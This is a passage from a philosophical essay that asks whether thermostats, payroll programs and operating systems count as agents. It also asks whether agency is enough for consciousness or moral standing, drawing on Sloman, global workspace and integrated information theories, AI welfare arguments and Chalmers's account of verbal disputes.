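A more direct reply is that a goal's origin doesn't change what it does now. Cameron (1998), in *The Naturalisation of Intentionality and Rationality Using Systems*, argues that agency has the same functional structure as regulation, the process by which a governor keeps an engine at a steady speed. Organisms and governors both act to bring about a certain state, even though evolution produced organisms' goals by accident and engineers chose those of governors. Cameron therefore counts both simple organisms and regulating devices as agents.

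Two computers could both start clearing memory when 200 megabytes are left, one because an engineer typed in the number and the other because it found the number by trial and error. Even if they behave identically from then on, Dretske's account could still treat them differently, because it depends on their histories. Butlin accepts an even stranger result, that an exact replica of a living adult, formed by chance in a swamp, would not immediately be an agent. Anyone who finds that hard to believe has a reason to judge a system's goals by what the system does now.

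By that standard, the operating system has goals. The number 200 guides what the computer does, the computer can fall short of it, and someone who changes the number can predict the effect. A thermostat has one such target. The payroll program has a function, as a heart does, and can perform it well or badly, but it doesn't compare anything with a target or make corrections.

The objection therefore shows that an operating system's goals differ in kind from a bacterium's, not that software has no goals. The operating system's own needs neither produce its goals nor keep them in place. Adding more self-repair doesn't change this. Some computers regularly compare their settings with a master copy and undo any changes, so if an intruder altered the memory threshold, the computer would restore it. But if an administrator changed the threshold in the master copy, the computer would enforce the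 new one just as reliably, even if it was bad for the computer.

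## Whether being an agent is enough for a mind, consciousness or moral standing

An operating system could pursue goals without being aware of anything. In *Virtual Machines and Consciousness* (2003), the philosopher Aaron Sloman and his colleague Ron Chrisley raised this problem by asking whether an operating system's file protection is conscious of attempts to violate access permissions.

Suppose Bob tries to open a file of salaries that only Ann may read. The operating system checks which account Bob's program is running under, compares it with the file's permissions, and refuses. It may also log the attempt. In one sense it has noticed what Bob is doing, because it would have opened the same file for Ann. But few people would say it feels alarmed or wonders why Bob wants to see the salaries.

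### A cluster of capabilities

Sloman and Chrisley thought that such questions have no definite answer because "consciousness" is a cluster concept. Sloman (2002), in *Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind*, explains that the word refers to a large, ill-defined collection of capabilities, and that there may be no particular subset of them that is necessary or sufficient. We apply the word confidently when nearly all the capabilities are present and withhold it when nearly all are missing, but our usage doesn't settle the cases in between.

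Even in familiar cases, it can be hard to say whether someone is conscious. In a later paper, Sloman points out that most people say someone who is asleep is unconscious, but many of them also say someone having a frightening nightmare is conscious.

The file protection has a few of the capabilities in the cluster. It detects Bob's attempt, distinguishes it from a permitted request and can keep a record of it. It doesn't imagine what Bob might do next or care that he tried. Sloman recommends asking about such capabilities separately, because the differences between them matter. He imagines one patient who knows what is happening around him but can no longer care about it, and another who cares but cannot know. Calling both patients "partly conscious" would obscure which capability each has lost.

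### Many states at once

Sloman and Chrisley's own theory is a kind of functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does rather than what it is made of. In an older version of functionalism, a system is in exactly one state at a time, and a table lists, for each possible input, what it will do and which state it will enter next. This works for a thermostat but is awkward for describing someone who is hungry, worried about missing a train and enjoying a song, because her hunger can go away while the worry remains.

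Virtual machine functionalism instead treats a mind as a running system with many states that exist together, interact and change separately. Sloman uses "virtual machine" to mean a running system of information-processing parts that is realised in hardware but described in non-physical terms. One of his examples is an operating system, which can be waiting for a disk, running short of memory and refusing a user a file all at the same time. With 20 such conditions, each independently true or false, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. The older kind of table needs an entry for every combination, whereas a programmer can describe the 20 conditions and how they affect one another.

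Many of these states don't directly affect anything observable. Sloman's examples of internal actions include changing the priorities of processes in a scheduler. He therefore rejects theories that define mental states only by a system's inputs and outputs. He also insists that a virtual machine's states are real causes, and compares them to poverty, which can cause theft though it is not a physical state.

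The parts of a virtual machine can change too, and Sloman and Chrisley compared an operating system to a child's mind in this respect. When someone plugs in a printer, the operating system can load new software and enter states that were impossible before, such as waiting for the printer to get more paper. Sloman thinks a newborn probably can't feel humiliated or wonder how long it has existed, because its mind doesn't yet have the parts those states require. But a child's mind develops many of its new parts by interacting with the world, while an operating system usually gets its new parts from programmers.

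Under virtual machine functionalism, whether a system has a mind depends on which kinds of states its architecture, meaning its parts and how they interact, can support. The view doesn't imply that an operating system has a mind just because it is a virtual machine, since a word processor is one too.

### Three layers of processing

Sloman and his colleagues divide the architecture of an adult human mind into three layers, which probably evolved at different times and now operate at the same time.

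| Layer | What it does | Thermostat | Payroll program | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | Responds automatically to conditions | Yes | Only while it is running | Yes, in many ways |
| Deliberative | Works out what would happen if it acted differently, and makes plans | No | No | Only in special cases |
| Self-monitoring, or "meta-management" | Observes, evaluates and redirects the system's own processing | No | No | In limited ways |

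Most of an operating system's work is reactive, including file protection and freeing memory. Sloman suggests that insects may have only a reactive layer, which would give them a kind of awareness sufficient to trigger suitable reactions. In this weak sense, we could also say that file protection is aware of Bob's attempt.

Some operating systems can deliberate a little. The banker's algorithm prevents deadlock by checking what could happen if the system granted a request. Suppose a computer has five tape drives. Process A has two and may need two more, process B has one and may need three more, and two are free. B asks for one. If B got it, only one drive would be free while A and B might each need two more, so neither could be sure of finishing. The system therefore makes B wait. This is "what if" reasoning, but about only one kind of question, and general-purpose operating systems rarely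 use the algorithm because programs don't usually declare in advance what they will need.

Self-monitoring is harder to judge. An operating system measures its own memory use, and the self-tuning scheduler evaluates its own settings. Neither can examine its processing in general, as a person can when she notices that she keeps returning to the same worry. Sloman thinks that a self-monitoring layer with access to the records that perception uses would produce qualia, the felt qualities of experience. If he is right, we need to know how much self-monitoring is enough. A short program that reads the file protection's log and adjusts the protection rules also monitors another part of the system, but it would be surprising if adding this program gave the computer experiences.

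The layers also limit which emotions a system can have. According to Sloman, primary emotions, such as many kinds of fear, require only the reactive layer and possibly an alarm that can quickly redirect the whole system. Grief also requires self-monitoring, because it involves losing some control over one's own thoughts. Operating systems have something like alarms, such as when Linux kills a process because it has run out of memory. But the reactive layer is necessary for fear and may not be sufficient, so this doesn't mean that Linux is afraid. Sloman wrote in 2002 that the AI systems of the time did not care whether they succeeded or failed, because they lacked the architecture for human-like wanting and caring.

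### Neither a sharp line nor a smooth scale

Sloman and Chrisley defended the view that possible designs form a space with many discontinuities. This is an alternative to both a sharp line between things with minds and things without them, and a smooth scale with thermostats near the bottom and people near the top. People who can't find a sharp line often conclude that there must be a smooth scale. But while quantities such as speed can vary smoothly, changes of structure come in steps. As Sloman notes, a working program can't contain half of a conditional instruction. Evolution also proceeds in steps, because genes can't vary continuously and there are only finitely many generations in any period.

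The history of operating systems includes such steps. Some early systems ran every program to completion before starting another. Sloman points out that we can't ask how many levels of interrupt priority such a system has, because it has no interrupts of that kind. Once engineers add them, the question has an answer. Another example is the step from Kagan and colleagues' Class II to their Class III, where a system begins to revise its own rule.

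Two designs may also each have something the other lacks. An operating system can keep an exact record of a million attempts to open files, which a mouse cannot do, but a mouse can be frightened. There may be no single scale for ranking them, so it would be misleading to say that the operating system has less of what a mouse has.

Someone could accept all this and still think that one of the steps is special because experience begins there. Sloman replies by considering "zombies", imaginary beings that process information exactly as we do but have no experiences. He argues that once we have described all of a zombie's internal states and their effects in detail, the claim that something is still missing becomes incomprehensible. Critics can understand the full description and still ask whether the being feels anything, so this reply will persuade mainly those who already lean towards functionalism.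 Chrisley and Sloman (2016) discuss a "revisionist" view on which qualia exist but may lack some features philosophers have traditionally attributed to them, such as being entirely private.

### Does an operating system have a global workspace?

Some theories of consciousness try to identify the special step. Global workspace theory concerns how information moves within a system. According to Scientific American's *Consciousness Might Emerge from a Data Broadcast*, the cognitive scientist Bernard Baars got the central idea from early AI systems in which specialised programs shared a store of information called a blackboard.

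*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) gives a current version of the theory. The brain has many specialised processors, such as those for vision, language and movement, which mostly work without consciousness. A piece of information becomes conscious when the brain selects it and broadcasts it to all these processors, so that a person can talk about it, remember it and combine it with other thoughts. A conscious machine would need both this global availability and the ability to monitor itself.

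In experiments, information enters the human workspace suddenly. About a quarter of a second after someone sees something, brain activity either dies away or amplifies itself and spreads widely, which researchers call ignition. The workspace can also hold very little at once, which is why people concentrating on one thing can fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit.

An operating system has many specialised processes that compete for the processor. But this competition determines which process runs, not which information the others receive. The operating system normally keeps their information separate by giving each process its own memory that the others cannot read.

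A low-battery notice is more like a broadcast, since it may cause the screen to dim, a backup program to wait and a warning to appear. However, many notices can go out together without competing for limited space, and each program responds as its programmers decided beforehand. The notice appears suddenly when the battery reaches a certain level, but nothing amplifies it or holds it for further thought. An ordinary operating system therefore falls well short of the workspace that Dehaene and Naccache describe.

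An operating system comes closer to meeting simpler versions of global workspace theory. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) describes a version that requires only suitable information processing for consciousness, such as competition for access to the workspace and wide, coherent sharing of information. The system need not resemble a human mind. A programmer could give an operating system a hub that picks the most urgent notice, holds it briefly and sends it to every other part. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) reports an even simpler case, in which two neurons connected to a small workspace meet the theory's functional criteria.

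Shevlin (2015), in *Cognitive theories of consciousness and the trivial realization argument*, uses such cases against a whole family of theories. If a theory says that some mechanism is sufficient for consciousness, and someone can build a very simple system that has the mechanism but isn't conscious, then the theory is false. Shevlin considers three replies, which would apply to the operating system with a hub as follows:

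- The operating system is conscious, however strange that sounds. Shevlin notes that many people would then feel that it has some moral status.
- The hub isn't really a global workspace. This requires an account of what is missing, and a programmer might then be able to add that too.
- The theory explains only which human states are conscious. It then has nothing to say about operating systems, and people must have something besides a workspace that makes them conscious.

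The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that we can know which reply is right. In *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?* (2026), he argues that even perfect evidence about people and other vertebrates would not show that global workspace theory holds for every possible system. He thinks a purely conceptual argument for the theory is also unlikely to succeed, because we can conceive of experiences outside the workspace, such as a faint background feeling of one's feet in one's shoes. On his view, the theory can't establish that an operating system with a hub is conscious, or that an ordinary one isn't.

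A program running on the computer may have a better claim to a workspace than the operating system does. Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found a small set of internal representations in its language model Claude that the model can report and uses for flexible reasoning. Dehaene and Naccache consider this an analogue of the global workspace, with early signs of self-monitoring, although they say ignition still needs fuller demonstration. If a model like this ran on a laptop, its workspace would not belong to the operating system, because the scheduler and file protection would have no access to its contents.

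### Integrated information looks at the hardware

Integrated information theory concerns what a physical system can do to itself, as Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) explain in *From cacophony to hierarchy*. The theory's answer doesn't depend on what the software does. Its measure, Φ (phi), depends on how far the parts of a system affect one another as a single whole.

For example, suppose two switches each copy the other's last position every second. If we separate them, we can no longer predict what either will do, so the pair has some integration. If each switch instead keeps its own last position, separating them changes nothing, so the pair has no integration. A large system also has none if we can divide it without losing anything.

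*Only what exists can cause* (2022) compares a circuit of four logic gates, the basic components of digital hardware, with a simple 117-gate computer that simulates everything the circuit does. The circuit is a single whole with integrated information above zero, but the computer as a whole has exactly zero. Some small groups of the computer's gates have trivial structures of their own, which would be the same whatever the computer was simulating.

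*What we are is more than what we do* (2021) concludes that, in general, an ordinary computer would probably split into many parts, whatever software it runs. One reason, which *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) attributes to the neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch, is that each transistor's behavior depends on only a tiny part of the rest of the machine. Simulating a brain would not change this, because, according to *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022), simulated neurons are not the kind of physical unit the theory counts. In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and Koch wrote that computers running such a simulation "would experience next to nothing".

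On this theory, then, only hardware could be conscious, so it is a mistake to ask whether an operating system is. Replacing Linux with Windows or a payroll program would make no difference. The theory also allows some very simple systems to be slightly conscious, so a four-gate circuit could be more conscious than an entire laptop.

Both halves of this result are open to challenge. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) reports that the philosopher David Chalmers has asked why ordinary computer architectures could not be conscious on this theory. The computer in the worked example has only 117 gates, while a real one has billions. Scott Aaronson showed that a large network of simple gates, connected in the right pattern, could have an arbitrarily high Φ without doing anything intelligent. Tononi accepted that the network would be conscious. Shevlin treats the case as an example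 of his own argument, and anyone who finds Tononi's answer unbelievable has a reason to reject the theory, along with its conclusion about computers.

| | Global workspace theory | Integrated information theory |
|---|---|---|
| What it examines | How a system shares information | How physical parts affect one another |
| Ordinary operating system | Lacks most of what the full theory requires | Not a candidate, because it is software |
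| Operating system with a hub | Might qualify on the simplest version | No change |
| Same software on very different hardware | No change | Could be different |

Neither theory depends on whether a system has goals, so both verdicts would stay the same even if everyone agreed that an operating system was an agent. Researchers who disagree about consciousness can agree that being an agent is not enough for it. Seth, Block and Tononi (2026), in *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be*, hold that evidence from neuroscience suggests intelligence is not enough for experience, and Lloyd said that a system could have free will without being conscious.

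### Could agency matter without consciousness?

*AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) describes pathocentrism, the view that a being's moral status depends on its capacity to suffer, as the standard view. On this view, nobody can wrong an operating system if it feels nothing. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) makes the more cautious claim that consciousness, or the capacity for good and bad experiences, may be enough for a being to matter morally for its own sake. This leaves open whether something else could also be enough.

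Agency is one of the proposed alternatives. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) mentions the satisfaction of desires as something that might matter morally without consciousness, and *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) adds agency itself and the potential to perfect one's capacities. One version of the argument goes like this:

1. Something has moral standing if things can go better or worse for it.
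2. Things go worse for an agent when it doesn't get what it wants.
3. A system can want things without being conscious.
4. So a system can have moral standing without being conscious.

Ordinary cases give the second premise some support. Suppose a woman wants her friends to be sincere, but they mock her whenever she leaves the room. She never finds out, and her experiences are just as pleasant as if her friends were sincere. Many people think her life is going worse than she believes. The case shows that some harms are not felt, but because she is conscious, it doesn't show that a being that never feels anything can be harmed.

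In *Artificial Persons*, the philosophers Ned Howells-Whitaker and Seth Lazar (2026) base their argument on John Rawls's account of who counts as a full and equal member of society, not on a theory of harm. Rawls required two "moral powers", the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity for a conception of the good, which roughly means an idea of what makes a life worth living. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires the ability to feel, so a system with both would be a person, able to make claims on others in its own right.

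Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think that reducing people to their pleasant and unpleasant experiences leaves out most of what we owe to one another. They also note that hardly anyone denies that pigs can feel, yet this has done little to protect them. A critic can answer that people are failing to treat pigs properly, which doesn't show that feeling matters less. Their argument also depends on Rawls's account. Someone who finds it absurd that an unfeeling machine could be a person might add a requirement of sentience or abandon the account. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar acknowledge both options but argue against them.

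### The thermostat objection

A thermostat is an agent by Franklin and Graesser's definition, and McCarthy was willing to ascribe to it the goal that the room should be OK. If agency is enough for moral standing, then a thermostat has moral standing, and opening a window in winter would frustrate something with moral standing. An operating system would have a stronger claim because it has more goals that can be frustrated.

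Most people find it absurd that an operating system could have moral standing just because it is an agent, and they conclude that agency is not enough. Consciousness has a similar problem, which weakens this objection. Requiring consciousness excludes simple systems only if the right theory of consciousness excludes them. If the simplest version of global workspace theory is true, an operating system with a hub would be conscious, and anyone who thinks that any experience is enough for moral standing would have to include it.

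One reply is that moral standing requires a richer kind of agency. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) sets aside the most basic kinds of agency and considers three more demanding ones:

| Kind of agency | What it requires | Operating system |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional | Setting and pursuing goals by means of beliefs, desires and intentions | Only if beliefs and desires can be as simple as McCarthy allowed |
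| Reflective | Also endorsing one's own beliefs, desires and intentions after reflection | No |
| Rational | Also assessing them rationally | No |

The boundary between intentional and reflective agency is the main one that excludes operating systems. Linux's kswapd daemon frees memory to maintain a certain reserve, but it can't consider whether that reserve is worth maintaining. Rawls's moral powers exclude operating systems even more clearly. Linux's Completely Fair Scheduler can't judge whether the weights it uses to divide processor time are just. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also require the moral powers to last over a complete life. An operating system may run for years, so it could last long enough, but it would still lack the powers. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't believe that current AI systems have these powers either, although they think it may soon be possible to build systems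 that do.

The demand for richer agency needs a justification beyond giving the answer we want. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar have one, because a system that can understand and offer fair terms of cooperation can take part in a society, unlike a thermostat. The demand is harder to justify in the argument from desires. If not getting what it wants is bad even for a system that feels nothing, it is unclear why this should be bad only for systems that can reflect on what they want. Defenders could say that a system without reflection has only targets, not real desires. They would then need a theory of desire that still covers animals and small children, or another basis for the moral standing of these groups, such as the capacity to suffer.

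Another reply is to accept the conclusion but give simple agents very little weight. If a thermostat or an operating system mattered one billionth as much as a person, nobody would have to think about it before turning off a laptop. But if five billion computers and phones are running operating systems, those systems would together count as much as five people. If we instead treated each operating system as 100 agents, because its scheduler, memory manager and other parts each pursue a goal, and gave each agent the same weight, the total would be 500 people. The total therefore depends on how we count agents, and that choice seems to have no moral importance.

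It is also hard to say what would be good for an operating system. If kswapd keeps failing to free 200 megabytes, an administrator can change the target to zero, and it will never fail again. On a simple view that counts only unmet goals, she has helped it. But a drug that removed a lonely person's desire for friends would not obviously make that person's life go well. Defenders of small weights could say that goals count only if they belong to the agent in some deeper sense, but that would be a version of the richer requirement.

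A small weight is different from a small probability. Someone might think that an operating system almost certainly has no moral standing, but allow a one in a billion chance that it matters as much as a person. In a simple expected value calculation, this is equivalent to being certain that it has one billionth of a person's weight. But evidence can change the probability. An engineer who thought that moral standing required reflection could lower her estimate to almost nothing on learning that an operating system can't reflect. Learning this wouldn't change the view of someone who gives every goal-directed system a small weight, because they already know that kswapd can't reflect and still give it some weight.

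## When the disagreement is about words

Franklin and Graesser count a thermostat as an agent, while Kenton and colleagues do not. They require different things of an agent, though neither side is mistaken about how thermostats work. Much of the argument about operating systems may also come from different requirements. To find out how much, we need a way to tell a disagreement about words from a disagreement about the systems themselves.

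### Arguing without the word "agent"

In *Verbal Disputes*, David Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because people disagree about what a word means. He begins with an example from William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. People disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "go round" means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it. Once people distinguish the two meanings, they no longer disagree.

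People often can't say exactly what they mean by a word, so Chalmers offers a test that doesn't need definitions:

1. The parties stop using the disputed word and its synonyms.
2. They look for a sentence in their remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about, and that was part of the original dispute.
3. If they find one, the dispute was at least partly about the world. If they don't, it was verbal, unless they have run out of words basic enough to express it.

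Suppose Ruth and Omar have both read the code of Linux's older scheduler, which always runs the process with the lowest total. Ruth says the scheduler is an agent, and Omar says it isn't. When they stop using the word "agent", Ruth says that each choice changes the totals the scheduler reads next, and that this keeps the shares even. Omar agrees, and adds that if a fault swapped two processes, the scheduler would keep making the wrong choice until an engineer fixed it. Ruth agrees. If they can't find anything else to disagree about, their dispute was verbal.

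Ruth and Omar can now bring back the word "agent" with labels, which Chalmers calls the subscript gambit. Agent₁ means something that acts so as to affect what it senses later, and agent₂ means something that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Ruth and Omar both accept that the scheduler is an agent₁ and not an agent₂. Ruth might insist that agent₁ is what agency *really* is. Chalmers would answer that she could be making a claim about how people use the word, which linguists can investigate, or about how they ought to use it. Omar wouldn't learn anything new about the scheduler from either claim.

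The same sentence can cause a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a substantive dispute between another. If Ruth expected the scheduler to learn to correct the swap, she and Omar could run the code to see who was right. If she thought it felt something when it fell behind, they would also have a real disagreement, but they might not be able to state it without using "conscious" or a synonym. Chalmers calls such words bedrock. Two people could agree about everything a mouse does and still disagree about whether it is conscious. Chalmers thinks the moral "ought" is bedrock too. "Agent" doesn't seem to be, since Ruth and Omar could easily explain what they meant by it.

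Read the Sequences, a website of essays on reasoning, recommends a similar technique and warns against inventing a replacement for the forbidden word. If Ruth called the scheduler "agentic" instead, the argument would start again.

Researchers can give up on a word too early. The forum post *We are confused about agency* compares agency to life, which takes many forms and depends on many mechanisms, and advises researchers to name narrower puzzles. One commenter replied that people could have said the same about biology before Darwin. Chalmers, for example, treats whether a whale is a fish as a verbal question when both sides agree that it has lungs and warm blood. The theory of evolution still gave biologists a reason to group whales with other mammals, because it explained why they share these features. A comparable theory of agency might give Ruth and Omar a reason to prefer one of their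 meanings, without changing what they already agree on.

### Four choices behind a verdict

Abel and colleagues argue that nobody can measure a system's agency without first choosing a reference frame. They divide Barandiaran and colleagues' 2009 conditions for agency into four and argue that each one requires a choice.

An observer first has to draw a boundary around the system. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of her or part of her surroundings, depending on what she is doing. Similarly, the part of the disk where an operating system stores pages that don't fit in memory could count as part of the operating system or part of its surroundings.

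The observer must then decide whether the system is the source of its actions. When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, we could describe the fall as the wall's action, but the energy came from the ball. A bird is more plausibly the source of its own flapping. Following Kenton and colleagues, Abel and colleagues say that the answer depends on which causal variables the observer includes, so whether a scheduler counts as the source of its actions can depend on whether the model includes its engineers.

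The third choice is what standard a system must meet to have a goal. We can describe any system that produces outputs as if it had one. For example, we can describe a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees as having the goal of doing so, and a rock as having the goal of rolling down a hill.

The same problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, a method for working out a system's goal by finding rewards that would make its behaviour the best available. A reward of zero for every outcome always fits. If turning the heat on and leaving it off are both worth zero, whatever the thermostat does is as good as any alternative. Researchers therefore need a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, to decide which goals are meaningful.

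Finally, the observer must choose what counts as adapting. Suppose a thermostat's policy is "heat on when cold, heat off when warm". Its output changes with the temperature, so it adapts if any change in output is enough, but not if the policy itself has to change. Abel and colleagues cite Lotfi Zadeh, who argued in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something.

### From a choice to an arbitrary choice

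Abel and colleagues make a good case that a verdict on agency depends on these choices. They also call the choices "arbitrary", which is harder to establish. They argue that reasonable choices can lead to different verdicts, but some of those choices may still be better than others.

The rock, like Dennett's lectern, gives us a reason to reject a standard that counts it as having goals. By that standard everything has goals, so we couldn't use the word to distinguish one thing from another.

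An experiment can help with the broken thermostat. If someone opens a window and the device turns up the heat until the room is back at 20 degrees, it still corrects errors, and perhaps only its dial is broken. If the device is stuck with the heat on, and the room just happened to settle at 20 degrees, the room will get colder and the device won't respond. An observer who wants to predict the temperature has a good reason to ascribe the goal in the first case but not in the second. A standard is still needed, because rewards of zero fit both results, but the experiment shows why some standards are more useful than others.

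A researcher's question can also be a reason to choose a particular definition of agency. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (Adlam, McQueen and Waegell, 2025) requires an agent to build a model of the world, use it to evaluate alternative actions, and reliably perform the best one. Its example is a person deciding whether to walk to campus. She values exercise at 5 and getting wet at −10, so walking is worth −5 if it rains and 5 if it doesn't. If the chance of rain is 0.8, the expected value of walking is (0.8 × −5) + (0.2 × 5) = −3, and she should take the bus if its expected value is higher.

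Adlam and colleagues allow that other fields may need other concepts of agency. They chose theirs to find out whether a purely quantum system could deliberate as people do. They argue that it couldn't, partly because deliberation requires copying the world-model to try out each action, and quantum physics rules out copying an unknown quantum state. This argument would not work for a definition that includes thermostats, because a thermostat has no world-model to copy.

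*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) also makes agenthood relative to choices, including how far ahead to look for the effects of a system's actions, but denies that this is "an arbitrary observer effect". The choices are part of specifying what is being described, and comparisons between systems have to use the same choices for each. A thermostat has almost no effect on a room in one second and a large effect in an hour, so it would be unfair to measure the thermostat over one second and a scheduler over an hour, then conclude that the scheduler has more influence.

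Abel and colleagues ask which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, and suggest that predictive or explanatory power might be one. That question would be strange if no frame could be better than another, so by "arbitrary" they may mean only that the system doesn't settle the choice by itself.

### Perspective and velocity

Kagan and colleagues object that frame-dependence makes agency "a property of perspective rather than of the system itself", and therefore not an objective feature of anything.

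One possible reply is that velocity also depends on a frame of reference. If a passenger walks at 1 metre per second towards the front of a train moving at 30, she is moving at 1 metre per second relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. Both figures are objective, because anyone who measures from the same frame will get the same result. Similarly, it could be an objective fact that a scheduler is an agent relative to one frame and not another.

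The comparison is incomplete because physicists can convert between frames. Anyone who knows the train's speed can calculate one of the passenger's velocities from the other. Nobody has a comparable rule for agency, and Abel and colleagues leave a mathematical definition of reference frames to future work. But the reply does show that something can depend on a frame without being subjective. Kagan and colleagues' own classes also depend on a choice about what to count as a system's rule and what to count as its memory.

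Russell and Norvig avoid the objection because they treat the idea of an agent as a tool for analysing systems. An engineer who finds it helpful to analyse a scheduler as an agent does not contradict a colleague who finds it unhelpful.

Their simplest example shows how a verdict can be relative and still definite. A robot vacuum cleaner with two squares to clean cleans the one it is on if that square is dirty, and otherwise moves to the other. Suppose it gets a point for each clean square at every step. Once both squares are clean, it gets 2 points per step, which is the maximum, even though it keeps moving back and forth. If it also loses a point for each move, it gets only 1 point per step and would do better to stay still. Whether the robot is rational depends on the scoring rule, but anyone who knows the rule can work out the answer.

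### Proposals to narrow the word

Some researchers think that using "agent" in so many senses does harm. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, describes two papers from one AI conference that both call their systems agents. One system connects several language models to make medical decisions, and the other uses programs trained by trial and error to play games such as hide and seek. Bent argues that such varied usage makes systems hard to compare, because each set of tests reflects its creators' idea of an agent, and that the confusion can spread to the public and to policy.

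Bent proposes three minimum requirements for an agent. It must have a lasting and measurable effect on its environment. It must pursue goals through multi-step plans that it adapts to the circumstances. It must also keep track of the state of its environment from one interaction to the next. Systems that meet all three requirements are then rated on five scales: interaction with the environment, goals, consistency over time, learning and autonomy.

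A thermostat would fail because it doesn't plan. An operating system meets the first and third requirements, but the second, planning, is harder to apply. Bent counts an ordinary robot vacuum cleaner as an agent, partly because navigating and returning to its charger are simple strategies with several steps. Linux has several ways to free memory and kills a process only as a last resort. Someone could call this a simple strategy or a series of reactions, so whether an operating system is an agent depends on what "planning" means.

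Bent expects some researchers to object that a loose definition encourages new ideas and that nobody can impose a strict one on a whole field. Bent replies that researchers can adopt the scheme voluntarily by stating which of the five scales their work concerns and how far along each one it goes. Stating this would help even if nobody accepted the proposal's minimum requirements. It is close to Chalmers's advice, because readers could learn what a system does without first agreeing on whether it is an agent.

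In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) sets a higher minimum. An agent must have standing commitments, perceive its situation, judge what matters in it, choose among permitted actions, and revise what it does in response to feedback. An agent may have each of these only in part, but a system that completely lacks one of them is not an agent.

The third element does the most to exclude simple software. Ferreira imagines an assistant that notices a critical warning from its user's workplace, several family messages about a school event, and an alert that the user hasn't moved for hours. The warning should normally come first, but not if the family writes that a child is on the way to hospital. An operating system also receives signals of different urgency, but it mostly ranks them by priorities that programmers or administrators set. A thermostat doesn't judge anything, because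 a fixed threshold determines when it responds. Ferreira concludes that thermostats and scripts merely react or execute.

### Three systems under eleven definitions

The table compares the main definitions. A dagger (†) marks a verdict given by the people who proposed the definition. The other verdicts come from applying the definitions.

| Definition | Main requirement | Thermostat | Payroll program | Operating system |
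|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig | Can be viewed as sensing and acting | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Franklin and Graesser | Acts over time, in pursuit of its own agenda, and affects what it senses later | Agent † | Not an agent † | Probably an agent |
| Kenton and colleagues | Would change its policy if its actions had different effects | Not an agent by itself † | Not an agent | Not an agent, if its rules are fixed |
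| Orseau and colleagues | Is better described by a goal than by a rule | About even † | Not an agent | About even for the scheduler |
| Kagan and colleagues (minimum only) | Revises its own rule | Fails † | Fails | Fails, if its rules are fixed |
| Foster | Generates its own policy | Not an agent | Not an agent | Not an agent |
| Barandiaran and colleagues | Acts by norms that arise from itself | Not an agent | Not an agent | Not an agent |
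| Abel and colleagues | Meets four conditions, relative to a frame | Depends on the frame † | Depends on the frame | Depends on the frame |
| Adlam and colleagues | Models the results of alternative actions and picks the best | Agent only in a broad sense † | Not an agent | Not an agent |
| Bent | Affects its environment, plans and keeps track of its situation | Not an agent | Not an agent | Unclear |
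| Ferreira | Has five elements, including judging what matters | Not an agent † | Not an agent | Not an agent |

The operating system gets much the same result as the thermostat in almost every row, although it is vastly more complex. Few of these definitions depend on complexity. They depend on how a system is connected to its surroundings or where its rules come from, and on these points an ordinary scheduler resembles a thermostat.

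Most conflicts between rows seem verbal, since each side could accept the other's description of what the thermostat does. Barandiaran and colleagues' requirement may be an exception, because people who never used the word "agent" could still disagree about whether a bacterium that stays alive has succeeded by a standard of its own. "Success" is close to the moral and evaluative words that may be impossible to replace with simpler ones.

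### Where a definition has consequences

Chalmers points out that some verbal questions matter a great deal. Whether an act counts as murder under the law can change someone's life, even if everyone agrees about what happened. He recommends asking what role we want a concept to play and then finding out what can play it. The concept of an agent has at least three roles to consider.

One is prediction. An administrator who hears that a scheduler is an agent may expect it to cope when a fault swaps two processes. That would be reasonable if the speaker were using Kenton's definition, but not if he were using Franklin and Graesser's. Under their definition, she can expect only that the scheduler will keep acting on the results of its own choices, which is how it starves one of the processes.

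Rules also depend on definitions. Suppose a company requires a person to approve every action that an agent takes. The rule might cover a few AI assistants under Foster's definition, but it would also cover the scheduler under Russell and Norvig's. The scheduler's turns last 24 milliseconds, so somebody would have to approve 2,500 decisions a minute for each processor. The company could avoid the problem by leaving out the word "agent" and listing the actions that need approval, such as sending money or deleting files.

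The second role concerns responsibility. Under Ferreira's theory, someone who authorises a system to act on their behalf, and can withdraw that permission, is responsible for what it does. If nobody has such authority over an agent, its current owner is responsible. Either way, the responsibility falls on a person or an organisation. So if a payroll program underpays Ann, her employer can't blame the software, even though calling it an agent could make that sound more plausible.

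Ferreira even treats a thermostat's temperature setting as a minimal authorisation of this kind, because somebody gives the device a task and can cancel it. This makes the thermostat a "delegated system" but not an agent. The *at* daemon seems to belong in the same category when a user schedules a job. So in this theory, whether software is an agent does not determine who is accountable for it.

Whether the software itself could deserve blame is a different question. Adlam and colleagues cite the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that responsible agents must be able to recognise and respond to reasons. A payroll program can't consider whether Ann's complaint is fair, so it doesn't qualify, whatever else we call it.

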